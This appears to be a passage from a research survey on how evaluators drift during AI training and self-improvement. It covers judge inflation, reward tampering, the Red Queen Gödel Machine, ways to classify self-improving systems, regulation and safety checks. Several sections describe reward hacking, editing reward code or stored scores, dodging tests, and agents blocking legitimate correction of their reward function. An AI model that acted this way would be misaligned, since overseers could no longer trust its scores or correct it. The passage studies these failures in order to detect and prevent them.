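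To separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge, write a(J, π) for the share of policy π's answers that judge J accepts, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. Then

a(J₁, π₁) − a(J₀, π₀) = [ a(J₀, π₁) − a(J₀, π₀) ] + [ a(J₁, π₁) − a(J₀, π₁) ]

The first bracket measures how much more the original judge likes the new answers, and the second how much more lenient the new judge is towards the same answers. In Zhou's experiment, the answers had changed. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the later wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems, up from 65%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them on the full test set:

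| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Training against the unanimous verdict made things worse, with the three judges jointly accepting 73% of wrong answers and a larger judge not used in training accepting 85%. Using different model families reduced the errors but didn't make the judges independent.

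The second bracket can also be large. In a separate test on programming problems, Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many answers under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one, although the answers were the same. A system that rewrites its judging instructions could therefore raise its score without improving any answers. This is a form of criterion drift, in which the evaluator's standard gradually moves away from what it was meant to measure.

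Low accuracy made Zhou's result more severe. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and Zhou had restricted the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 9 points. With a Gemma policy, three of five runs showed the inflation.

Making the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's worked much better than adding judges. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem again while checking, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. As a training reward, a version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, although accuracy stayed flat. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare final answers. On programming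 problems, committing to a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable, because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

The same kind of gap can appear without a language-model judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a robotics system whose changes repeatedly passed their tests while the robot never completed the intended task.

### Cycling between policy and evaluator

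A policy and evaluator can also keep changing without improving. Let x measure how much the policy favours padding over a confident tone, and y how much the evaluator penalises padding rather than a confident tone. If the policy's reward is −xy and the evaluator trains to maximise xy, following their gradients gives

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

The derivative of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the pair moves in a circle indefinitely. The policy pads its answers until the evaluator penalises padding, switches to confident claims until the evaluator penalises those, and then returns to padding. Each update responds sensibly to the other side's current position, but the system makes no lasting progress. Pooling old and new examples, as in iterated RLHF, lets the evaluator learn to penalise both padding and confident claims.

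### When influencing the evaluator pays

Besides exploiting the evaluator's mistakes, a policy can raise its score by interfering with the evaluator, its inputs or its recorded scores. This is called reward tampering. Examples in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) include editing the reward function's code, distorting the feedback that trains it, and corrupting the information it receives about the world.

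In their analysis, an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can cause it and the event raises the reward the agent observes. They draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the agent's actions, through the reward function, to later rewards. The agent can gain by changing the reward function only if such a path exists, and even then it may not.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for doing its task, over three steps. It could instead use the first step to change the reward function, earning nothing on that step but 10 points on each of the next two. An agent that maximises its total observed reward would tamper, because it would get 20 points instead of 3. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that judge all future outcomes by their current reward function. Under that function, tampering earns nothing, so the agent does its task. But such an agent may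 still gain by blocking a legitimate correction to its reward function, if it foresees that the corrected function would lead it to act in ways that score poorly under the current one.

In self-rewarding training, the policy can influence its future evaluator, because the model that learns from the answers also grades the next round. As in iterated RLHF, ordinary training does not account for this influence, but an incentive to exploit it can arise if rewards accumulate across an evaluator update. The incentive can also arise in a search that favours agents whose descendants score well, because lineages that make the evaluator more lenient would then spread even if no agent plans this. Planning may matter too, since Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments in which behaviour learned in exploitable environments extended to reward tampering.

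### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine searches for better agents while controlling when their evaluators can change. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Iacob and colleagues' system uses testing instead of proof, and it edits code and prompts while leaving the models' weights unchanged.

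Each candidate is a workspace containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta-agent that edits the workspace. The search alternates between testing candidates and creating edited copies of them, favouring lineages whose members have done well. It divides this work into epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator for each kind of work that needs judging. That evaluator judges every candidate until the epoch ends.
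2. During the epoch, the system tests new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of labelled examples such as papers with known acceptance decisions.
3. At the end, a challenger replaces the frozen evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor. The current evaluator wins ties.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the work itself and any results from fixed tests, and rescores old work when the search returns to it.

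For example, a coding agent may have passed eight of ten tests and received nine approvals from a reviewer. Replacing the reviewer erases the approvals but not the test results. If the approvals were kept, the search would add together verdicts based on different standards.

The anchor score is a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution. An evaluator that is right on 40 of 50 examples scores 0.69, while one that is right on 9 of 10 scores 0.64. A few lucky results are therefore not enough for an evaluator to be promoted.

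If the system could measure anchor accuracy exactly, every replacement would raise it, and no displaced evaluator could return. If its estimates can be off by up to η, a replacement can lower accuracy by as much as 2η. In the main coding run, the system replaced its reviewer 11 times but used only 8 different reviewers, so some returned. The anchor score still rose overall, from 0.03 to 0.48.

That run used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model. The best coding agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search whose evaluators stayed fixed, a difference of only two tasks. On another benchmark, Polyglot, which had 166 tasks, the results were 71.7% against 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

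It is also unclear whether better reviewing caused the gain on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last approved at least 82% of the failing patches it saw, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The winning coder appeared after only three replacements, while these lenient reviewers were still in use. The gain may instead have come from work on the reviewer that also improved the coder, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared code or changed both roles.

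### What the paper-writing panel measured

The largest reported gain was in writing scientific papers, where no program can check quality. Four AI reviewers each assessed 100 papers from each writer:

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's published reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
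| Red Queen's own reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Mean acceptance | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Finding the best Red Queen writer took about five times as many search tokens as finding the baseline writer, but a Red Queen writer found with about as many tokens as the baseline still reached 38.8%. Without the system's own reviewer, the increase is still from 25.7% to 43.7%, so that reviewer's preferences don't explain the whole gain.

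The panel's results are good evidence that the writers became better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some that had not guided their search, but much weaker evidence that the papers became better science. The writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, so they could share blind spots like those in Zhou's experiment. The reviewers also applied very different standards, accepting between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers. No human expert assessed the papers.

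In proof writing, the lead did depend on the system's own grader. Across three graders, the best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the Red Queen grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. That grader, which uses a rubric developed during the search, gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs, compared with 40% and 45% for the other two.

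Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct reviewers' leniency towards AI-written papers. Each time they replaced the reviewer, they added the AI papers that the old one had accepted to a pool, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, versus 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. It accepted 32% of a set in which half the papers deserved acceptance. The method counts every acceptance in the pool as a mistake, so it would also teach a reviewer to reject good AI papers.

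### Should the evaluator change?

Saturation is a good reason to change a learned evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the search could no longer use it to choose between writers. Training against J-Zero's frozen judge stopped producing gains after three iterations. A fixed evaluator also keeps the same flaws throughout training, which gives the policy more time to exploit them.

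Keeping the evaluator fixed makes scores comparable and removes one way for a policy to influence its own reward. It works especially well when the evaluator can check correctness. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 3 points without inflating the judge's scores. In the office-workflow experiment, the benchmark's fixed scores led to better results than an evaluator that evolved without outside feedback. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues also find that improvement is strongest when feedback comes from formal verifiers and weakest when it comes from a model's assessment of itself.

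These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the evaluators that benefited from changing were mostly learned judges with obvious limits. When a reliable test or proof checker exists, it makes sense to keep it fixed and use a changing evaluator only as a supplement. If the policy passes every test, harder tasks can restore the training signal without lowering the standard.

When no such check exists, freezing the evaluator within each epoch and requiring its score on an anchor to improve is much safer than letting it change freely. The anchor then limits how far the evaluator can be trusted. Iacob and colleagues note that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one confines them to the judgements it contains. An evaluator might become better than its anchor, but its score on the anchor could not show that.

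## Classifying a training system by what happens to its evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps each evaluator fixed within an epoch but replaces its reviewers many times over the full search. Whether its evaluators count as fixed therefore depends on the period examined, so a classification has to state its time span. It also has to cover everything that affects a score, because a developer can freeze a judge's weights and still rewrite its rubric.

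The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what belongs to the system and over what period to classify it.
2. List everything that could change the score of a given answer.
3. For each item, find out how often it changes and who supplies the information for the change.
4. Sort the system into one of three classes: its evaluator is fixed, retrained on outside labels, or changed by the system itself.

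### Boundary and time span

The system includes the policy, any model that shares its weights or learns from its answers, and any program that automatically changes those models. Human labellers and separate models that training never updates are outside sources of judgement. In iterated RLHF, the reward model learns from the policy's answers, so it is part of the system, but the labels it trains on come from humans outside it.

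A component's role depends on how the system uses it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot's world model, which predicts what will happen next. The robot may use the model to plan movements, or the training program may use it to generate practice. Similarly, a language model that answers prompts in one stage and grades answers in another counts as an evaluator when it grades.

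The time span can be one run, a series of rounds or a model's whole development. Several systems from earlier sections change class when the span gets longer:

| System | Within one round | Over several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Fixed | Retrained on outside labels |
| Christiano and colleagues' original system | Retrained on outside labels | Retrained on outside labels |
| Self-rewarding training | Fixed | Changed by the system |
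| R2M | Changed by the system | Changed by the system |
| J-Zero | Fixed while the solver trains | Changed by the system |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Fixed | Changed by the system, with an anchor |

The evaluator in self-rewarding training counts as fixed within a round because the model grades all the answers before DPO starts. Christiano and colleagues' system has no such fixed period, because people kept comparing clips while the policy trained.

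A complete label therefore states the span of training it covers, for example "fixed within each round, retrained on human labels between rounds". Looking at a model's whole development also helps avoid a limitation that Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge in their survey of self-improving systems. If one system improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods, their classification records three separate improvements but cannot record that they are connected.

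### Everything that can change a score

Retraining is the obvious way for an evaluator to change, but a score can also change in ways that nobody would call retraining:

| Part | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Reward-model or judge weights | A provider updates the model behind an unchanged name |
| Judge prompt | An automatic optimiser rewrites it |
| Rubric | A model adds criteria after reading new answers |
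| Tests and reference answers | An agent writes new tests or regenerates the expected outputs |
| Normalisation | The program divides scores by a running estimate of their spread |
| Scoring code and stored scores | A policy with access to the files edits them |

A simple check is to store a few hundred prompts and answers before the run, score them again at intervals, and see whether the scores change. A judge that samples its verdicts will give the same answer slightly different scores, so the average change matters more than any single one. If two gradings of the same answer typically differ by 0.5 points, the average change over 400 answers has a standard error of 0.025, and a shift of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

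This check can miss changes that affect none of the stored answers, such as a new criterion about a kind of answer the policy hasn't yet given. It also can't show where a change came from, which requires tracing the labels, prompts and code behind it.

The source of the information matters more than who starts the retraining. If a scheduled program retrains the reward model every night on new human comparisons, the verdicts come from outside the system even though no person starts the job. If an engineer manually launches a job that uses the reward model's own scores as labels, the information comes from inside the system. R2M works like the second job.

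Some changes mix the two sources. Ackermann and colleagues' method reuses the original human comparisons but weights each one using the policy's probabilities. This is still retraining on outside labels, because people supplied every verdict, but a full description of the system should include the policy's influence on the weights.

### The three classes

An evaluator is fixed if nothing on the list changes during the chosen span. It is retrained on outside labels if the changes come from human judgements, or from a program or separate model outside the boundary. This class includes a rubric that a person rewrites, even though no weights change. An evaluator is changed by the system itself if the policy, its answers or the evaluator's verdicts determine the new standard.

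When parts of the evaluator fall into different classes, the whole system belongs in the class that gives it the most influence over its own scores. A system with a frozen reward model therefore belongs in the class "changed by the system" if the policy writes even one scoring criterion. Recording that criterion's share of the score is still useful, because a policy has far less to exploit when the share is 5% than when it is half.

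When a provider silently updates the evaluator during a run, the change comes from outside the training system, but the developer may know nothing about the labels behind it. Scores from before and after the update are not comparable, and the run can't count as training against a fixed evaluator. Using a dated version of the model avoids this problem.

The closest published match to these classes is an item in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's October 2026 census of research on recursive self-improvement. It records whether the evaluator stays fixed, people change it, or the system changes it, and in the last case whether a fixed external reference controls the change. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 14 let the system change its evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 had no such reference.

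These counts are approximate because an AI assistant proposed most of the census's codes, and in a random sample its first pass matched the final codes 81% of the time. The split is still useful because a system that must pass an outside check before replacing its evaluator is much more constrained than one that can adopt any standard.

### Hard cases

PPO's value function changes throughout training, but this doesn't change the evaluator, which is the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 4 and the value function predicts 1, which gives an advantage of 3. If the value function later predicts 3.5, the same answer has an advantage of only 0.5, but the reward model still scores it 4. Han and colleagues make a similar distinction for robots, treating the gathering of optimiser statistics under an unchanged procedure as part of carrying out that procedure. The value function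 would become an evaluator if the developer added its predictions to the reward or used them to choose between finished policies.

Systems that use group-normalised scores are harder to classify. In the earlier GRPO example, the correct answer's advantage fell sharply when an overrated answer was added to the group. The reward model and the normalisation rule stayed the same, so the evaluator is fixed. But the normalised scores always average zero within a group, so only the raw scores can show progress.

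If the program normalises scores by dividing them by a running estimate of their spread, and that estimate falls from 2 to 1, the effect is the same as halving β. The policy's own answers have then changed the objective, although the reward model's ranking is the same. Such a run still has a fixed reward model, but its description should list the changing scale separately.

A related problem arises when the reward is based on winning against the policy's current answers. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the win rate stays near 50% however much the policy improves, because the opponent improves too. Comparing new answers with a stored set of old ones makes progress visible.

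Resetting the reference policy changes the penalty but not the reward model. After training with β = 1, the invented warranty answer has a net reward of 0.71. If the developer then makes the trained policy the new reference, the penalty falls to zero and the net reward rises to 4. The evaluator is still fixed, since the answer's score is 4 both times. But the penalty now measures how far the policy moves from one that the system itself produced, so describing the system only as having a "fixed reward model" omits an important change.

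Changing the training prompts also leaves the scoring function unchanged, but it can make average scores misleading. Suppose a policy averages 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.3 on hard ones. Its overall average is 0.55 when half the prompts are easy and 0.70 when 80% are, even though the policy and evaluator are the same. If the system writes a new test along with each new task, however, it also sets the standard for that task, so its evaluator belongs in the class of evaluators changed by the system.

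The most serious disagreement is over how to classify a system with a frozen judge whose files the policy can edit. The judge's weights may never change, but a policy with write access could alter the rubric, the tests or the recorded scores. The evaluator then stays fixed only if the policy leaves it alone, and the policy's behaviour is what the evaluator is supposed to assess. It is therefore safer to treat the system as able to change its own evaluator as long as the policy has that access, even if the files are intact.

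Chen, Wang and Qu describe a line of safety research that reaches the same conclusion about safeguards in general. Whatever influences the agent can also reach any control inside the agent's running environment, so the control has to run somewhere the agent can't modify.

A policy can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without changing the evaluator. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a policy could pass by ending its program before the tests ran. The same program would have passed at any point in training, so the test suite was fixed but flawed. If the policy had edited the test file, later programs would have received different scores, and the evaluator would no longer have been fixed.

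A system can also change what counts as success without changing its scoring code. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks. Partway through, it detected that candidates were setting records on its development metric without improving on an external target. It then revised its search to count a high score on the unchanged metric as evidence against a candidate.

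In this case the change was probably an improvement. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human submission. A system that changes its own evaluator needs closer scrutiny than one that doesn't, but we can't tell from the class alone whether a particular change did harm.

### What counts as an improver

Whether a system counts as recursive self-improvement usually depends on its improver. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, define the improver as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In symbols,

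X_(k+1) = I_k(X_k; Φ_k)

where X is whatever the system is changing, I is the improver and Φ is the feedback it uses. In a run with a fixed reward model, X is the policy's weights, I is PPO with its settings, and Φ is the reward model's scores. The policy changes many times, but the procedure that changes it stays the same.

Besides this repetition, recursive self-improvement requires the system to change its improver and then use the new improver to make later changes. The new improver doesn't have to be better than the old one, so Han and colleagues distinguish a system that revises its learning process and keeps using the revision from one whose revised process demonstrably produces larger gains.

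Sources disagree mainly about whether the evaluator is part of the improver. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) includes reward code and verifiers in the improvement process, so changing them makes the loop recursive. Han and colleagues also include the procedures that construct feedback. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish structural changes, which alter the improver, from criterion changes, which alter the evaluator or the definition of success.

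*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) divides the evaluator's work between two components, the trainer and the improvement mechanism. The trainer includes the optimisation algorithm and the reward model that turns answers into training signals. The improvement mechanism includes the test used to decide whether to adopt a new version of the system. Only changes to the improvement mechanism count as recursive, so a change to the same judge could count if the judge is used to test new versions, but not if it is used to score answers for training.

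An improver can also change while the evaluator stays fixed. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tested this with a simulated robot arm controlled by a frozen language model. The system rewrote both the model's instructions for operating the arm and the instructions for writing them. It could not read, train on or modify the tasks that served as the independent evaluator.

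The improved operating instructions led to 18 to 42 more passes on 99 held-out episodes than the original ones. The system also adopted one rewrite of its method for improving the instructions, but three runs per method were too few to establish that the new method was better. The experiment was a clear attempt at recursive self-improvement, and its independent evaluator never changed.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) includes in its definition an outer evaluation that stays the same along the whole chain of versions. Each new version must achieve a further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. The evaluation can stay fixed because a fixed program can run an improvement procedure stored as code, which the system can rewrite. The requirement is sensible because a changing standard would make it hard to tell whether the later improver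 was more effective.

### Where the taxonomies put each system

Chen, Wang and Qu's July 2026 survey comes closest to using the evaluator as its main dividing line. It defines bounded refinement as improving a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement as changing the system together with the criteria or machinery of improvement, without a fixed external anchor. Training against a fixed reward model is therefore bounded refinement. The survey also classifies systems by who validates each change. In a typical run, the reward model provides the signal automatically, while people check the results and decide whether to deploy the policy.

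Iterated RLHF falls between these definitions. Its reward model changes, so the evaluator isn't fixed, but the changes are based on new human judgements from outside the system. The class "retrained on outside labels" exists mainly to cover this gap.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's census sorts changes into four kinds: task-local corrections, which affect only the current answer; persistent changes, which affect later tasks; and the structural and criterion changes described above. The only changes a fixed-reward run makes are persistent changes to the policy's weights. Because one system can make several kinds of change at once, listing them gives more information than assigning the system a single level.

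Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a safety survey from September, use three dimensions:

- Persistence is how long a change lasts. Changes to a policy's weights last into later versions.
- Mutable scope is what the system can change. In a fixed-reward run, this is only the policy's parameters.
- Loop closure is how much the system does without outside intervention. A fixed-reward run generates and scores answers automatically, but people usually choose the prompts and approve the result.

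Gong and colleagues would therefore call the run persistent adaptation. They reserve "recursive development" for systems that modify how they generate, evaluate or admit future updates. They also note that these dimensions can vary independently, so a system might change its evaluator often but need a person to approve each change.

The level schemes instead give each system a single number. Chen, Ge and colleagues put a system at L2 (self-evolution) if its updater is fixed, and at L3 (recursive self-improvement) if it revises its updater. The table compares three kinds of system. In the last column, the system rewrites the procedure that proposes and selects changes, but its evaluator stays fixed.

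| Scheme | Fixed reward model and improver | System retrains its own reward model | System rewrites its improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and Qu | Bounded refinement | Open-ended if no outside anchor remains | Bounded refinement |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng | Persistent change | Persistent and criterion changes | Persistent and structural changes |
| Gong and colleagues | Persistent adaptation | Recursive development | Recursive development |
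| Chen, Ge and colleagues | L2, self-evolution | L3, recursive | L3, recursive |
| Han and colleagues | L1 if the gain lasts | L2, recursive | L2, or L3 if it produces larger gains |
| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | L1 if people make the changes, L3 if the system does | L3, not recursive | L4, recursive |

Level numbers can't be compared across schemes. "L3" can mean recursive self-improvement, a demonstrably better improver, or self-improvement without recursion. In the six-level robot scale that Yang and Xu use, it means an improvement that carries over to new tasks.

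The two schemes disagree most about iterated RLHF. Chen, Ge and colleagues assign L3, their highest level, when a retrained evaluator guides the next policy update, even if a separate mechanism does the retraining. Read literally, this would make ordinary iterated RLHF a case of recursive self-improvement. The robot scale would keep it at L0, the lowest level, because its lasting changes depend on human labelling during improvement.

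A fixed-reward run with an ordinary optimiser is not recursive under any definition that requires the improver or evaluator to change. An older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy is looser. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that his "weak" form of recursive self-improvement covers optimisation within a fixed framework, such as an automatic search for better neural-network designs. A fixed-reward run would fit that description. Only his "strong" form requires the system to get better at improving. Anyone who calls a real system recursive should therefore say which definition they are using.

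### When an AI wrote the reward model

Suppose a language model writes the program that scores answers, and the developer freezes that program before training begins. The evaluator is fixed for that run, because who wrote the program doesn't affect any score during it. Over the model's whole development, the classification differs across three versions of this case.

In the simplest version, an unrelated model writes the program once and has no further role, so the evaluator is also fixed throughout development. The system being trained has no influence on its evaluator, though the developer should still look for shared blind spots.

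In another version, the policy's predecessor writes the reward code, training produces a new policy, and that policy revises the code before the next run. The evaluator stays fixed during each run, but the system changes it between runs. Han and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case. They count revised reward code as an inherited process revision if the system keeps it and uses it to train the next policy, even when the program that generates the code never changes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* would also call this recursive, but *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* would not, because the reward code is part of the trainer.

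The last version adds a person who must approve each revision. This lowers the degree of loop closure and lets the person reject a lenient standard, but the policy still supplies the content of the revisions. If the reviewer only checks that the code runs, the system still effectively changes its own evaluator, whereas testing every revision against a fixed set of human judgements gives the system an anchor.

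Chen, Wang and Qu's word "external" is hard to apply here because a scoring program can remain unchanged in a protected folder and still contain the preferences of the model it will train. A safety assessment should therefore record who wrote the evaluator as well as when it last changed.

### Company policies, bills and the EU AI Act

Company policies mostly set thresholds based on what AI can do for research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to its models' capabilities, has a threshold for AI research and development. The April 2026 version clarified that threshold, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. The earlier threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate scaling.

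OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 used the term "recursively self-improving" and equated it with fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

None of these thresholds depends on whether an evaluator changes. A company could cross them while testing every new model on the same benchmarks. Fixed tests can contribute to faster AI development, as they did with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering programs. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, an automatic evaluator scored every candidate program, and AlphaEvolve found faster matrix-multiplication code that Google then used in its own AI infrastructure. A small model that rewrites its own rubric, however, would fall far short of every threshold.

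The main US bill on superintelligence also defines it by capabilities. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the term means AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement that adds systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

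An agent that can disable its own shutdown might well be able to edit its evaluator too, but the bill's summary doesn't use the ability to edit an evaluator as a test. The proposed agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. This monitoring could cover the time when an evaluator is changing, although the change itself wouldn't trigger the ban.

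Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the bill with Sanders, has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026) reported that Casar considered it a priority for the next Congress. The proposal concerns AI that builds better AI. Because that description depends on who does the building, it would apply whether or not the tests for the new AI stayed the same.

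The EU AI Act (2024) comes closer to the subject because Article 15 has a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. A self-confirming loop between a policy and its evaluator could fall under this rule once the duties for high-risk systems apply, but the rule doesn't cover a loop that runs only during research before release.

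Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer specified in advance and documented in the original assessment. For example, a recruitment tool might retrain its reward model every month on the choices of human recruiters. If the developer described the retraining and its expected effects beforehand, the monthly updates would probably not need a new assessment. A developer would find it much harder to specify in advance what a tool that rewrites its own hiring criteria will do. The Act therefore distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones, regardless of whether they affect the policy or its evaluator.

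## Choosing the safety analysis for each class

A system's class determines how its scores can mislead. A fixed evaluator may be accurate at the start of a run but wrong about the answers the policy later learns to give. Retraining the evaluator can introduce new errors at every update. A system that changes its own evaluator can also lower the standard, so that its scores rise even if its answers don't improve. Each class in the table therefore needs the safety analysis required for the classes above it, as well as its own.

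| Class | What the developer must show | Main tests | Results that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Scores still track quality on the policy's latest answers | Independent labels for a fresh sample of those answers; repeat scoring of stored answers | Independent quality falls while the score rises; stored answers get different scores |
| Retrained on outside labels | The same after every update, and no loss of accuracy from one evaluator to the next | Both evaluators on old and new labelled pairs; rescoring of the same answers; risk change under a common evaluator | The new evaluator loses accuracy or stops separating good answers from bad; a measured harm becomes more common |
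| Changed by the system | All of this, and control of the standard by people outside the system | A fixed outside reference for every version; a check of who can approve changes; a rehearsed rollback | The reference doesn't confirm a reported gain; the system can edit the reference or approve its own change; the rollback fails |

Sampling error alone can produce a small fall in scores, so the developer should choose a margin before the run, such as two standard errors. No margin applies to access, so if the system can edit its own reference, the work should stop even when every score looks good.

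### Testing a fixed evaluator on new answers

Razin and colleagues' experiments showed that a reward model's ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a policy will train. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives another reason for this. Accuracy counts every misranking equally, but some misrankings do no harm in policy-gradient training and some even help. Measures that accounted for this usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. A developer therefore needs labels for answers from the run itself.

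The latest answers are the most useful to label. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the updates that raise an overoptimised policy's reward also steer it towards answers that the reward model misjudges. A developer might label 200 random answers and the 100 with the highest scores. The random sample gives a fair estimate of the average error, while the high-scoring answers are more likely to reveal an exploit.

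The developer also has to confirm that the evaluator is fixed. *QuantiBias* (2026), which benchmarks bias in compressed language models, reports sending the same 150 answers to a hosted Gemini judge on two consecutive days. On the second day, the judge changed its label for 24 of the 75 answers it had originally marked "endorse" and moved no answers into that category, although the researchers had changed nothing on their side. Random variation would probably have moved some answers in each direction, so the judge's standard had probably shifted. A Claude judge repeated 95.3% of its decisions about whether an answer belonged in the "endorse" category.

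### The change in risk between versions

When the evaluator changes, the developer needs one common yardstick for successive versions of the system. In their September 2026 survey, Gong and colleagues define the change in measured risk as

Δr = r(new version; J\*, E\*) − r(old version; J\*, E\*)

where r is the rate of a particular harm, J\* is a common evaluator and E\* is a common test environment. A positive value means that the harm has become more common.

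Suppose a coding agent breaks a permission rule in 2% of 1,000 test tasks before an update and in 3.5% of another 1,000 afterwards. The rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7. If the developer had instead graded each version with its own evaluator, and the updated version's evaluator missed half the violations, the measured rate would have dropped from 2% to 1.75%.

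Each harm needs its own measurement, because fewer privacy leaks don't make up for more sabotage. The difference also doesn't prove that the update caused the harm. To test whether it did, Gong and colleagues recommend starting two runs from the same state and freezing the suspected source of change in one. For example, both runs could train the policy while only one retrains the judge.

The developer should also keep rejected candidates, which can help it check whether the selection rule favours harmful ones. In Gong and colleagues' example, two proposals have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%. Choosing between them at random would give an average rate of 20%, so a rule that always picks the second raises the rate by 10 percentage points.

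### Rescoring the same answers

A developer can learn whether and how an evaluator has changed by grading the same stored answers with both the old and the new version.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with 348 machine-learning research proposals and two successive versions of each of three judges. Each pair of judges differed in its own way:

- Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Recalibrating the scores can largely correct the average in such a case.
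- Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single adjustment to the old scores can fix this, so the developer has to rescore the old work or keep the old judge.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still dealt with each proposal's details. A judge that has stopped distinguishing between answers is unusable for selection.

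Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls to the judge. The developer should reject the new judge if more than half its scores have the same value, or if it separates good examples from flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations. If the old and new judges' rankings differ more from each other than each judge's rankings differ between two passes, the developer should rescore old work or keep the old judge. If the rankings pass this test but more than 10% of decisions at the selection threshold change, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so other developers should treat them as a starting point.

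The choice of test answers also affects the measured shift between graders. Gemma 4 appeared 0.30 standard deviations harsher than its predecessor on a specially constructed set of proposals, but only 0.11 harsher on an ordinary set. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the specially constructed set understated the shift, giving 0.45 instead of 0.73. A good set should therefore include ordinary answers from the current policy as well as clear successes and failures.

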